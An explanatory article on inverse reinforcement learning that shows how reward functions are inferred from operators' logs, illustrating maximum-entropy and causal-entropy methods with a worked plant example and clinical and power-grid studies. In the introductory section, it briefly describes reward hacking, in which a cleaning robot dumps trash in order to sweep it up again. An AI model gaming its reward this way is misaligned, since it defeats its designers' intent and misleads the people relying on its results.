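# Learning operator preferences from logged decisions with inverse reinforcement learning and contrastive trajectory encodings

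## Inferring what an operator wants from a record of decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a numerical score for outcomes and searches for behaviour that earns a high total, whereas IRL infers the score from the behaviour. Operators, the people whose decisions steer a machine, vehicle or process, produce records of their decisions as they work. For example, a ship's systems store headings and speeds, and a plant's control room stores temperatures and valve settings.

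The input is a log of the states an operator faced and the actions the operator took. The output is a preference model, usually a reward function under which the logged behaviour makes sense. An engineer can build that model into a controller, an automatic system that runs the process or advises the person running it, so that the controller works towards the operator's aims. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published real-world application used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, in a model with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

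Writing a reward function by hand is often no easier than inferring one. A lecture in McGill University's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* describes an attempt to write one for a complex of hydroelectric plants in Quebec, with three turbines and weekly decisions. The researchers wanted to produce as much power as possible, but the river also needed enough flow for fish to pass, the turbines had to hold a steady speed in weeks 43 to 45 so that fish could spawn, and the second reservoir had to stay above a minimum level. They spent a long time trying to capture all this in one reward function. A major obstacle was reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward without doing what its designer meant. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a household robot that earns a reward each time it sweeps up trash, and so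 may dump the trash out and sweep it up again. The Quebec team ended up using a randomised search among simple control rules.

### States, actions and rewards

In a made-up example, a plant is either normal or hot each hour, and the operator either waits or cools. Whatever the plant's current condition, it will be hot the next hour if the operator waits and normal if the operator cools. Each hot hour carries a penalty of 2, and each hour of cooling carries a penalty of 1.

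The plant's condition is the state, *s*, and the operator's choice is the action, *a*. The transition dynamics, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), give the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. In this plant every such probability is 0 or 1. A policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …), is one sequence of states and actions, such as a shift or a voyage. A trajectory used as evidence of what the operator wants is called a demonstration.

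The reward function, *r*(*s*, *a*), scores each state and action. Costs are negative rewards, so waiting in a normal hour earns 0, cooling in a normal hour −1, waiting in a hot hour −2, and cooling in a hot hour −3. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further in the future: a reward *t* hours away counts for γ^*t* of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten hours off weighs about 35% of what it would weigh now. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted total:

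*V*^π(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … | *s*₀ = *s* ]

Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process. The word "Markov" marks the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. To find the best policy it helps to have a value for each action separately, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), which counts the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

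*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*), where *V*(*s*) is the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) available in *s*

This is the Bellman equation. Suppose that the operator of the example plant cools every hour. Starting from normal, the operator pays 1 an hour for ever, which comes to −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Starting from hot, there is one extra cost of 2 in the first hour, so the value is −12. To check that nothing beats constant cooling, one can work out what a single hour of waiting would do:

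| State now | Action | Reward this hour | Next state | Discounted value of next state | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Cool | −1 | Normal | −9.0 | −10.0 |
| Normal | Wait | 0 | Hot | −10.8 | −10.8 |
| Hot | Cool | −3 | Normal | −9.0 | −12.0 |
| Hot | Wait | −2 | Hot | −10.8 | −12.8 |

The value of cooling is 0.8 higher than that of waiting in both states, because the operator accepts a penalty of 1 now to avoid a penalty of 2 an hour later, which is discounted to 1.8.

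That calculation ran forwards, from costs to behaviour. In the inverse problem, the two costs are unknown, and the record contains only triples (*s*, *a*, *s′*), each giving a state, the action taken and the state that followed. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) says the problem is "inverse" because the data omit rewards, and finds the same structure in records of physicians' treatment decisions, workers' choices between job offers and pilots' helicopter flights.

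Using a reward function assumes that everything the operator cares about fits on one scale, so that enough of one good can always make up for a little less of another. Some priorities do not allow such trade-offs. In the McGill lecture's example, the operator of the hydroelectric plant may put avoiding a flood strictly first and consider the water level in the second reservoir only to break ties. No reward function expresses that ordering exactly, although a best policy for it still exists.

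### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the log by supervised learning, without using a reward. It treats each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as its label, and typically maximises the probability of the recorded actions. If the log of the example plant contains only cooling, the cloned policy cools in both states. The method needs no model of the dynamics and does not assume that the operator chose well. IRL is more demanding in both respects, because it assumes that the operator was pursuing something with at least some success, and many of its algorithms solve the whole decision problem again for each candidate reward.

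The extra work can be useful when conditions change. Suppose engineers fit a vent to the plant, so that waiting leads to a hot hour only half the time. The operator's preferences are the same, but the best action is different. Cooling still lowers the reward by 1, but the expected loss it prevents has dropped to 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, so waiting is better by 0.1. A controller that has the reward function and the new dynamics can recalculate and wait, which gives values of −9 from normal and −11 from hot. The clone keeps cooling and gets −10 and −12. A policy combines what the operator wants with how the machine behaved at the time, so neither can be updated separately when the machine changes, whereas the reward function keeps the two separate.

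All this depends on having inferred the right reward, and several rewards can fit the same log. An operator who put the cost of a hot hour at 3 would also have cooled constantly before the vent, but would be right to keep cooling after it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" and call this a presupposition of the field. The vent example supports this claim for the true reward, but less so for an estimated one.

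A second argument for inferring the reward is that it can require less data. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. One alternative method copied the expert's action in any cell that the expert had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. Others learned how often the expert took each action in each region. Reward inference came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than any of them, since it had only 64 weights to learn and could then plan a route through cells that no demonstration had visited. The test met three conditions that favor reward inference but that few plants meet: the expert was optimal, the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the program received, and the program could solve the grid exactly.

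As a rule of thumb, the McGill lecture suggests cloning when the policy is simpler to learn and inferring the reward when the reward is simpler. An operator who opens a valve whenever a gauge passes a mark has a policy that fits in one line, so a reward model would add little. A ship's master choosing routes through changing weather may have a very complicated policy but only a few stable concerns, which would favor inferring the reward. Cloning is also weaker in long tasks, because small copying errors can lead the machine into states that the operator never encountered.

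Economists have argued over the same choice. Their "reduced-form" models summarise behaviour, as cloning does, and their "structural" models infer the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust illustrate the difference with Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been among the highest in the world for so long that there is little past variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that reduced-form models can also make some predictions of this kind if the policy has varied enough in the past. Similarly, a clone could have learned both of the plant operator's habits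 if the log had covered periods with and without the vent and recorded which was which.

### Preferences shown in action and preferences stated

Economists and psychologists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) places IRL in that tradition, but most work on eliciting preferences deals with single choices, whereas IRL deals with sequences. In the two-state plant, for example, an operator who cools a normal plant incurs a cost of 1 with no benefit in that hour. An analyst who looked at that hour alone might conclude that the operator likes running the cooler, because the choice makes sense only in light of the following hour.

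The other way to learn preferences is to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of behaviour and say which they prefer, and a program fits a reward function to their answers. Language model developers use it with pairs of responses to the same prompt. The McGill lecture reproduces part of an influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Most of the tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts to learn, and new behaviours such as a backflip took about an hour.

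The usual statistical link between answers and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If clips A and B have total rewards *R*(A) and *R*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

and training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. Suppose that clip A covers a normal hour with cooling, worth −1, and clip B a hot hour without it, worth −2. The model then predicts that the operator will choose A about 73% of the time. Run backwards, a 73% share of answers for A implies a gap of 1 between the two.

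Asking people to compare behaviours has some clear advantages over learning from logs. People need only recognise good behaviour, not produce it, so someone who cannot do a backflip can still teach one. The researcher also chooses what to ask and can show people rare or dangerous situations without causing them, whereas a log covers only situations that occurred. A logged action also depends on both the operator's aims and what the operator believed the action would do. An operator who thought the plant cooled itself overnight would wait in the evening, and an analyst unaware of that belief could mistake the waiting for indifference to heat. A person comparing two finished clips can see the outcomes.

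Logs already exist, often in large quantities, and they record decisions that had real consequences for the people who made them. Collecting comparisons takes up operators' time and relies on judgements made away from the job. An analyst can infer a reward function from either kind of evidence, but comparisons require a model of how people answer questions, while logs require a model of how people act over time and of the dynamics of the process they are acting in.

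### Early history

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a given control law and looked for every performance index (control engineering's counterpart of a reward function) for which that law is optimal. He fully analyzed the problem for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. In that setting, a stable law is optimal for some such index exactly when feedback does not magnify the effect of component variations at any frequency. RAND's *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* also worked back from an optimal policy to the criteria that could have led to it.

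Within a year, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) tried to apply the idea to human operators in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They took published equations describing how people track a moving signal with a hand control, fixed the weight on control effort at 1, ignored the reaction delay, and solved for the weights the equations implied for different kinds of tracking error. Some of the weights came out negative, as if the operator welcomed larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler instead suspected that a quadratic index was the wrong form, or that the equations left out signals the operator was responding to. In one case they could remove the negative weight by adding a missing variable. They called the data inconclusive, as there was generally one subject per condition. Their results were an early sign that a strange inferred preference may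 come from a poor description of the operator's behaviour.

Economists came to the same problem separately. In 1987 John Rust, later a co-author of the 2026 survey, studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine and do routine maintenance or pay a large sum to replace it. Rust estimated the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising, which the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* present as IRL under another name.

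In machine learning, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the general task of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of its surroundings. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) judged Ng and Russell's original algorithm not very practical but an important first step. Later methods, such as maximum-entropy IRL, dealt more directly with behaviour that is not perfectly consistent.

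In 2004, Abbeel and Ng changed the goal to matching the expert's performance. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane a car is in and how close the nearest car is, and looked for a policy whose discounted feature totals matched the expert's. Such a policy must do nearly as well as the expert under the true weights, whatever those are. To test the method, one of them drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The program's driving looked like the demonstration in every style. It gave collisions a negative weight for the careful style and a positive weight for the reckless one. Abbeel and Ng thought that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but their guarantee covered only the policy's performance.

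## What operators' logs contain and leave out

In Abbeel and Ng's driving test, the simulator supplied each state and action in the form their program needed. But logs from working installations have sensor readings at uneven intervals, and commands are in a separate file or missing. An analyst has to turn these records into trajectories before any learning starts, and each step of that conversion adds an assumption about the operator. Many of the best-documented examples come from intensive care, where the operators are clinicians and the process they manage is a patient's condition.

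### From raw record to trajectories

The analyst first cuts the log into episodes. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, kept each patient's record from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it. Fitting one reward function to such episodes assumes that the clinicians pursued one goal throughout, although in the early hours they may not have known that the patient would develop sepsis. The end point also matters, because many algorithms give no value to anything after the last step. An operator who saves fuel for the next shift then seems to value unburnt fuel for its own sake.

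Most methods are also designed for decisions at regular intervals, whereas clinicians may act within minutes in an emergency and then change nothing for hours. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on historical records and found that 43 had resampled the data, typically into fixed windows. Researchers often pair the actions in one window with the readings from the window before, as Sun and Tang did, so that a treatment cannot affect the readings that supposedly prompted it. But this can reverse the apparent order of events. If a nurse sees a high glucose reading at 10:20 and raises the insulin at 10:30, and the windows run from 8:00 to 10:00 and 10:00 to 12:00, the nurse appears to have responded to the earlier, normal readings, and the extra insulin appears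 to have led to the high glucose. In real insulin records, this reversal affected over 70% of the readings and responses that shared a window. Averaging also hid dangerously high and low readings and merged separate decisions into one.

Frost and colleagues then trained policies on records from 30 simulated patients with diabetes. Policies trained on four-hour windows, a common choice in sepsis research, did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the records, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Evaluation on the resampled records did not reveal the failure, because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals and using a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on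 real records and also favoured the shorter ones, though the pattern depended on the training method. Both studies trained policies on a known reward. The risk is probably at least as great for IRL, because a reversed pair makes the operator seem to seek the outcome that the action was meant to prevent.

Choosing which features describe the state assumes that the operator treated any two situations with the same features alike. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied which distinctions a dataset must keep for analysts to estimate how well a different policy would have done. In one public dataset of news recommendations, Yahoo! had reduced 1,193 features of each user to six. If two kinds of user have the same six numbers, no amount of further data will answer a question that depends on telling them apart. The same summary can be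 enough to compare two policies but not to estimate the value of either. Operators also remember earlier readings, so Sun and Tang passed 38 features per time step through a neural network that condensed the patient's history.

Some records show what happened but not what the operator did. Ship-tracking data, for example, give positions and speeds but no helm orders. An inverse dynamics model can fill in the missing actions. It learns from cases with known actions to predict which action led from one state to another, and then labels the rest. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) trained such a model on remotely steered robots and used it to label synthesised robot videos. It also measured the lag between each command and the robot's recorded position to align the two. The labels are guesses. According to *An Introduction to World Models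 for Generalist Agents* (2026), several actions may produce similar outcomes. A plant's temperature, for example, may fall because of an open valve or a cold night. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the worst errors occur at the edges of the data. Those edges include emergencies, which may reveal the most about an operator's priorities.

Recorded actions need grouping as well. Sun and Tang sorted doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions. A model built on those actions cannot represent a preference between two doses in the same level.

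The last step is to mark which actions were available. Suppose the cooler in the two-state plant was out of service for a month and the analyst does not know. The log shows the operator waiting every hour. With the same discounting as before, that makes sense only if a hot hour costs less than about 1.11, so the analyst would estimate a cost below 1.11 when the true cost is 2. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows the same error in a small simulation. The demonstrator took a free route when it was open and otherwise took a route that cost 1. The free route was usually closed, so a program that ignored the closures learned a reward that favoured the costly route. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a wrong list of options pushes the estimate strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

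### Missing reasons and missing alternatives

Even a well-prepared trajectory rarely includes the operator's reasons. Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, when they tried to learn from the dispatchers of the French transmission grid using about 485,000 snapshots of the grid, taken every five minutes between November 2011 and August 2016. Dispatchers have to keep power lines from overheating, and the cheapest way to do so is to change how lines connect at substations. The snapshots show each change of connection but not its purpose. A dispatcher might have been relieving an overloaded line, preparing for maintenance, or checking that a breaker still opened. Learning Go from expert play is easier because every move is an attempt to win.

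Donnot and colleagues looked for protective changes by working out what would have happened without them. They combined the grid's connections at one moment with the production and consumption recorded up to 24 hours later, then simulated the resulting flows. If a line went above 95% of its thermal limit, some change made in between might have been protective. They then tested the changes one at a time to see which would have removed the overload on its own. For the first half of 2012, they computed 1.16 million hypothetical grids, of which 81,476 were unsafe. A single change fixed 17,587 of these (22%), and those changes included 3,266 different actions.

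The filter selects changes that would have protected the grid, whatever the dispatcher's reason for making them. A maintenance switch that happened to relieve a line would pass. Some protective changes would fail, because the test checked only for overloads with every component working, while dispatchers also keep the grid safe against the loss of any one component. Testing for that too would have required 10,000 times as much computation. Using the filter also means assuming in advance what the dispatchers wanted. Because it is designed to remove maintenance actions, a preference model trained on the remaining actions could capture little of how dispatchers weigh security against maintenance.

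This approach depends on having a good simulator, because a log contains only the course of events that the operator chose. If the operator of the example plant always cools, the log may never show what happens after waiting. On a power grid, the missing outcome can be computed from the physics of power flow, but few hospitals or plants have anything comparable. Much of the later grid research has trained programs directly on simulators. The French grid company RTE launched a series of competitions of this kind in 2019, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys. According to the survey, human operators often rely on experience in real time because simulations take a lot of computation. Some of that experience is missing from any simulator. For example, Donnot and colleagues describe dispatchers who rarely use a breaker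 because they know it is in bad shape.

### When the operator knew more than the log shows

To an analyst who does not know about the worn breaker, the dispatcher seems to choose a roundabout solution for no reason. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a driver can hear car horns but the dataset contains only images. IRL tends to attribute such behaviour to the operator's preferences or to how reliably the operator acts on them, because those are the only things it can adjust.

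Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how a missing variable can make good decisions look like mistakes. In their example, doctors always give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly. The data are equally consistent with every doctor having chosen well. Which explanation to prefer depends on whether the analyst trusts the data collection or the doctors more.

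Benac and colleagues side with the doctors and ask how much missing information that would require. Their method first runs ordinary IRL on the recorded features, *x*, to find one reward function, *r̄*, for all trajectories. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory *n* its own adjustment:

*r*ₙ(*x*, *a*) = *r̄*(*x*, *a*) + Σₖ κ(*x*, μₖ) *z*ₙ,ₖ,ₐ

Each μₖ is a point in the space of recorded features, and κ is a weight that equals 1 at that point and decreases with distance. *z*ₙ,ₖ,ₐ is a bonus or penalty for taking action *a* near that point. The program searches for small adjustments that make the recorded actions likely, and measures their size by summing the absolute values of *z*. It therefore changes the reward, although the stated aim is to find the smallest change to the observations. The change in reward represents whatever the log left out.

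The tests of the method used three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, a simulated expert crosses a square and turns left or right according to a hidden signal, while the program receives only positions. The cancer simulator has 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The intensive-care data cover 1,684 admissions of patients with low blood pressure, with an hourly choice of no treatment, a vasopressor, fluids or both. In the cancer and intensive-care tests, the researchers hid some features to see whether the adjustments grew.

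| Task | Hidden signal or features shown | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | One hidden signal | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | One hidden signal | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate turns | Two hidden signals | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
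| Cancer | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the areas where the expert had to choose a direction. Elsewhere ordinary IRL was already almost perfect.

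The size of the adjustments closely follows the amount of missing information. Two linked turns need no larger an adjustment than one turn, because one signal determines both, but two separate turns need an adjustment about twice as large. In intensive care, adding features that predict little barely changes the size, while adding useful ones cuts it by more than half. In the cancer test with time only, the adjustments also cluster where ordinary IRL fails, around months 3, 9 and 22.

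The improved match with clinicians' actions is weaker evidence, because the program fits each adjustment to the same actions it then has to match. In the intensive-care test, it has 120 adjustable numbers per admission for an average of about 59 hourly decisions. A penalty drives most of the unneeded numbers towards zero, but some improvement is still almost guaranteed. The method also cannot distinguish missing information from differences in what clinicians want or mistakes they make, since any of these would require adjustments. It is most useful as a warning that the recorded features do not explain the decisions, but it cannot recover what is missing. For sepsis, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists some possibilities for what is missing, including clinicians' judgement, earlier treatment and efforts to control the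 source of infection.

### What a well-informed operator never demonstrates

Hidden information causes a second problem when a controller takes over. The best behaviour for the operator is not the best behaviour for a controller that knows less, a difference called the imitation gap. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of people picking fruit, who reach for one that looks ripe and leave it on the branch if it feels hard. A robot without a sense of touch should look at doubtful fruit from several sides, but the pickers never demonstrated this because they didn't need to.

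In one example, gold worth 10 is behind one of two doors and a tiger worth −100 is behind the other. The expert knows where the tiger is and goes straight to the gold. A naive imitator sees the expert open each door half the time, does the same, and averages −45. An agent could instead listen at the doors first, which subtracts 1 from its total. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, that agent gets 9 every time (ignoring discounting). But no demonstration includes listening, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) makes the same point about an image-reading model whose teacher sees only the relevant part of each picture. The teacher's answers never show how to find that part, however a trainer reweights them. Logs from an operator with a good forecast have a similar gap. In a patient-scheduling test in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial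 Optimisation* (2026), an expert who could see future arrivals tended not to turn away high-priority patients, and a policy without that foresight could not reliably do the same.

Sometimes a controller can work out the hidden facts from what has happened so far in the episode. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this on a choice between five levers, one of which was correct in each episode. The expert knew which one, while the learner received only unreliable feedback after each pull. In some settings, a learner trained purely on the expert's records picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right only a fifth of the time even after 2,000 steps. Every past action in the records came from someone who knew the answer, so the learner treated its own first guess as evidence of the correct lever. Learners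 that could practise in the environment during training matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. This remedy requires access to the plant or a simulator, and it assumes that the controller will receive useful information without making a special effort to collect it.

Vuorio and colleagues address the case where the controller has to make an effort to gather information. They first use Bayesian IRL to infer a probability distribution over reward functions, taking into account what each expert knew. The designer then lists the states used to gather information and sets a prior on their value relative to the best reward. Finally, a program trains in a simulator to find the policy that does best given its uncertainty about the situation.

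In the two-door problem, the agent listened more and found the gold more often as the value the designer assigned to listening approached the value of the gold. When the two values were equal, the agent never stopped listening. In a larger maze with images as input, a middle range of values led to about as much exploration as a hand-written reward. With the inferred reward alone, the agent started by choosing a door at random.

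The method therefore needs knowledge from outside the demonstrations to close the gap. In these tests, the designers knew which states were useful for exploring, and the program had an exact method for inferring the hidden situation from its observations. For a real plant, someone would have to estimate what an extra inspection costs. Vuorio and colleagues suggest identifying the exploratory states from safe behaviour by non-experts, which in a plant might mean using the shifts of trainees who had to go and check.

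## Recovering a reward function from demonstrations

Once an analyst has turned a log into trajectories, the learning program needs a rule for choosing among reward functions. The classic rules assume that the reward is a weighted sum, θ · φ(*s*, *a*), of features φ(*s*, *a*), which are measurable quantities the operator might care about. In the example plant, the features are whether the hour is hot and whether the operator cools. The operator's true weights are −2 and −1, and the program has to estimate them from the log.

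### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng matched an expert's feature totals because those totals determine a policy's total reward when the reward is a weighted sum of features. In the example plant, any policy that averages 4 hot hours and 20 cooling hours a day has an average daily reward of −2 × 4 − 1 × 20 = −28.

Toussaint's lecture slides *Inverse RL* (2024) describe the procedure as a loop that starts with an arbitrary policy. Each iteration looks for reward weights, limited in size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list of policies.

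Matching features still doesn't determine a unique reward function or behaviour. Weights of zero make every behaviour optimal, and very different behaviours can share the same totals. Suppose the log of the example plant holds four three-hour shifts, each starting from a normal hour. In three of them the operator cools every hour. In the fourth the operator cools, waits and cools, which makes the third hour hot. The averages are 0.25 hot hours and 2.75 cooling hours per shift. No single sequence of actions can match these fractions, so the program has to mix sequences. It could copy the log's own mixture, or replace cool-wait-cool with wait-cool-cool, which also has one hot hour and two cooling hours. It could even cool every hour in seven shifts out of eight and wait twice before cooling in the eighth.

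### Maximum-entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated features and has the highest entropy, meaning that it otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. Any other matching distribution would favour some trajectories without support from the features.

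Let *f*(τ) be the feature totals of trajectory τ, and *f̃* the operator's average totals. The program maximises the entropy, −Σ *P*(τ) log *P*(τ), subject to two constraints: the average of *f*(τ) must equal *f̃*, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Attaching multipliers θ and λ to the constraints and setting the derivative with respect to each *P*(τ) to zero gives

−log *P*(τ) − 1 + θ · *f*(τ) + λ = 0, and therefore *P*(τ) = exp(θ · *f*(τ)) / *Z*(θ)

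where *Z*(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · *f*(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The multipliers θ came in only to enforce the matching, but they act as reward weights, since θ · *f*(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Doubling all the weights therefore describes an operator who chooses more consistently, which is the job of the rationality parameter in other models.

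To find the weights, the program maximises the average log-probability of the recorded trajectories:

*L*(θ) = θ · *f̃* − log *Z*(θ), with gradient *f̃* − Σ *P*(τ) *f*(τ)

The gradient of *L* is the operator's average features minus the model's. If the operator had fewer hot hours than the model predicts, the program lowers the weight on hot hours. When each action has only one possible outcome, *L* has no local peaks lower than its maximum, so small steps along the gradient lead towards the best fit.

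Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route with 22 features covering its road types and turns. The program learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for a rule that predicted the fastest route. The improvement is modest because the fastest-route rule is already good, but the learned weights also summarize the drivers' preferences in an interpretable form. For example, each additional road segment counted against a route as much as 1.4 extra seconds of driving.

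### Why random dynamics need a different entropy

A taxi driver's turn has a predictable result, but in many plants an action's outcome is partly random. The 2008 paper handled this by multiplying each trajectory's weight, exp(θ · *f*(τ)), by the probability of its transitions, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Where the effect is large, the resulting model treats operators as if they could partly control random outcomes.

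Suppose the example plant has the vent, so that waiting leads to a hot hour only half the time, but a hot hour now has a reward of −10. At the first decision of a two-hour shift, waiting has an expected reward of −5 and cooling has a reward of −1, so a sensible operator cools. In the trajectory model, waiting without a hot hour has weight ½ × e⁰ = 0.5, and waiting with one has weight ½ × e⁻¹⁰, which is almost zero. Cooling has weight e⁻¹, or 0.37. The model therefore predicts that the operator will wait 58% of the time, and a heavier penalty on heat would barely lower that figure. To explain an operator who nearly always cools, the program would have to assign a positive reward to cooling.

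The trouble comes from the quantity that the method maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the process as well as the randomness of the operator's choices, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra amount "bonus entropy". Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed it by counting only the randomness of each action given what the operator could know at that moment:

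*H* = E[ −Σ log π*ₜ*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) ]

The word "causal" refers to this restriction: an action can depend on past states but not on future ones. Maximising causal entropy while matching features leads to a policy that a program can compute by soft value iteration:

*Qₜ*(*s*, *a*) = θ · φ(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *Vₜ₊₁*(*s′*)

*Vₜ*(*s*) = log Σ exp *Qₜ*(*s*, *a*), summing over the actions available in *s*

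π*ₜ*(*a* | *s*) = exp( *Qₜ*(*s*, *a*) − *Vₜ*(*s*) )

These are the Bellman equations with the maximum replaced by a smoother function, which gives every action some probability. The program averages over random outcomes before it exponentiates, so in the vent example it compares −5 for waiting with −1 and predicts waiting only 2% of the time. If outcomes are certain, the two kinds of entropy give the same model.

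Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the full algorithm:

1. Start with any weights, such as zero.
2. Work backwards from the last time step, computing *Q*, *V* and the policy at each step.
3. Run that policy forwards from the starting states to find its average feature totals.
4. Add to the weights a small multiple of the operator's averages minus the policy's, and return to step 2 until the two nearly agree.

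The causal entropy approach tolerates imperfect demonstrations. In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to a good controller's actions to produce five clumsy demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter. A margin-based method learned a poor controller from them, because no cost function made such flying optimal. The best controller for the costs learned with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better.

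Economists reached the same equations from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the decision-maker always picks the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random amount that the analyst cannot see. Kang proves that, with a standard distribution for those amounts, the choice probabilities are identical to those of the causal-entropy model. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a log of states and actions whether an operator chose at random or responded to something unrecorded. Rust's study of bus engines used much the same algorithm, with value iteration nested inside a search for the best-fitting payoffs.

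### One gradient step on the example plant

The four shifts described earlier are enough to show the algorithm at work. The plant has no vent in this example, and future rewards count in full. With both weights at zero, every action is equally likely. The first hour is always normal and each of the other two is hot half the time, so the model averages 1 hot hour. It cools in half of the three hours, which makes 1.5. With a step size of 1, the first two steps are as follows:

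| | Hot hours | Cooling hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's average | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Model's average with zero weights | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| First step, which also gives the new weights | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| Model's average with the new weights | 0.24 | 2.54 |
| Second step | +0.01 | +0.21 |

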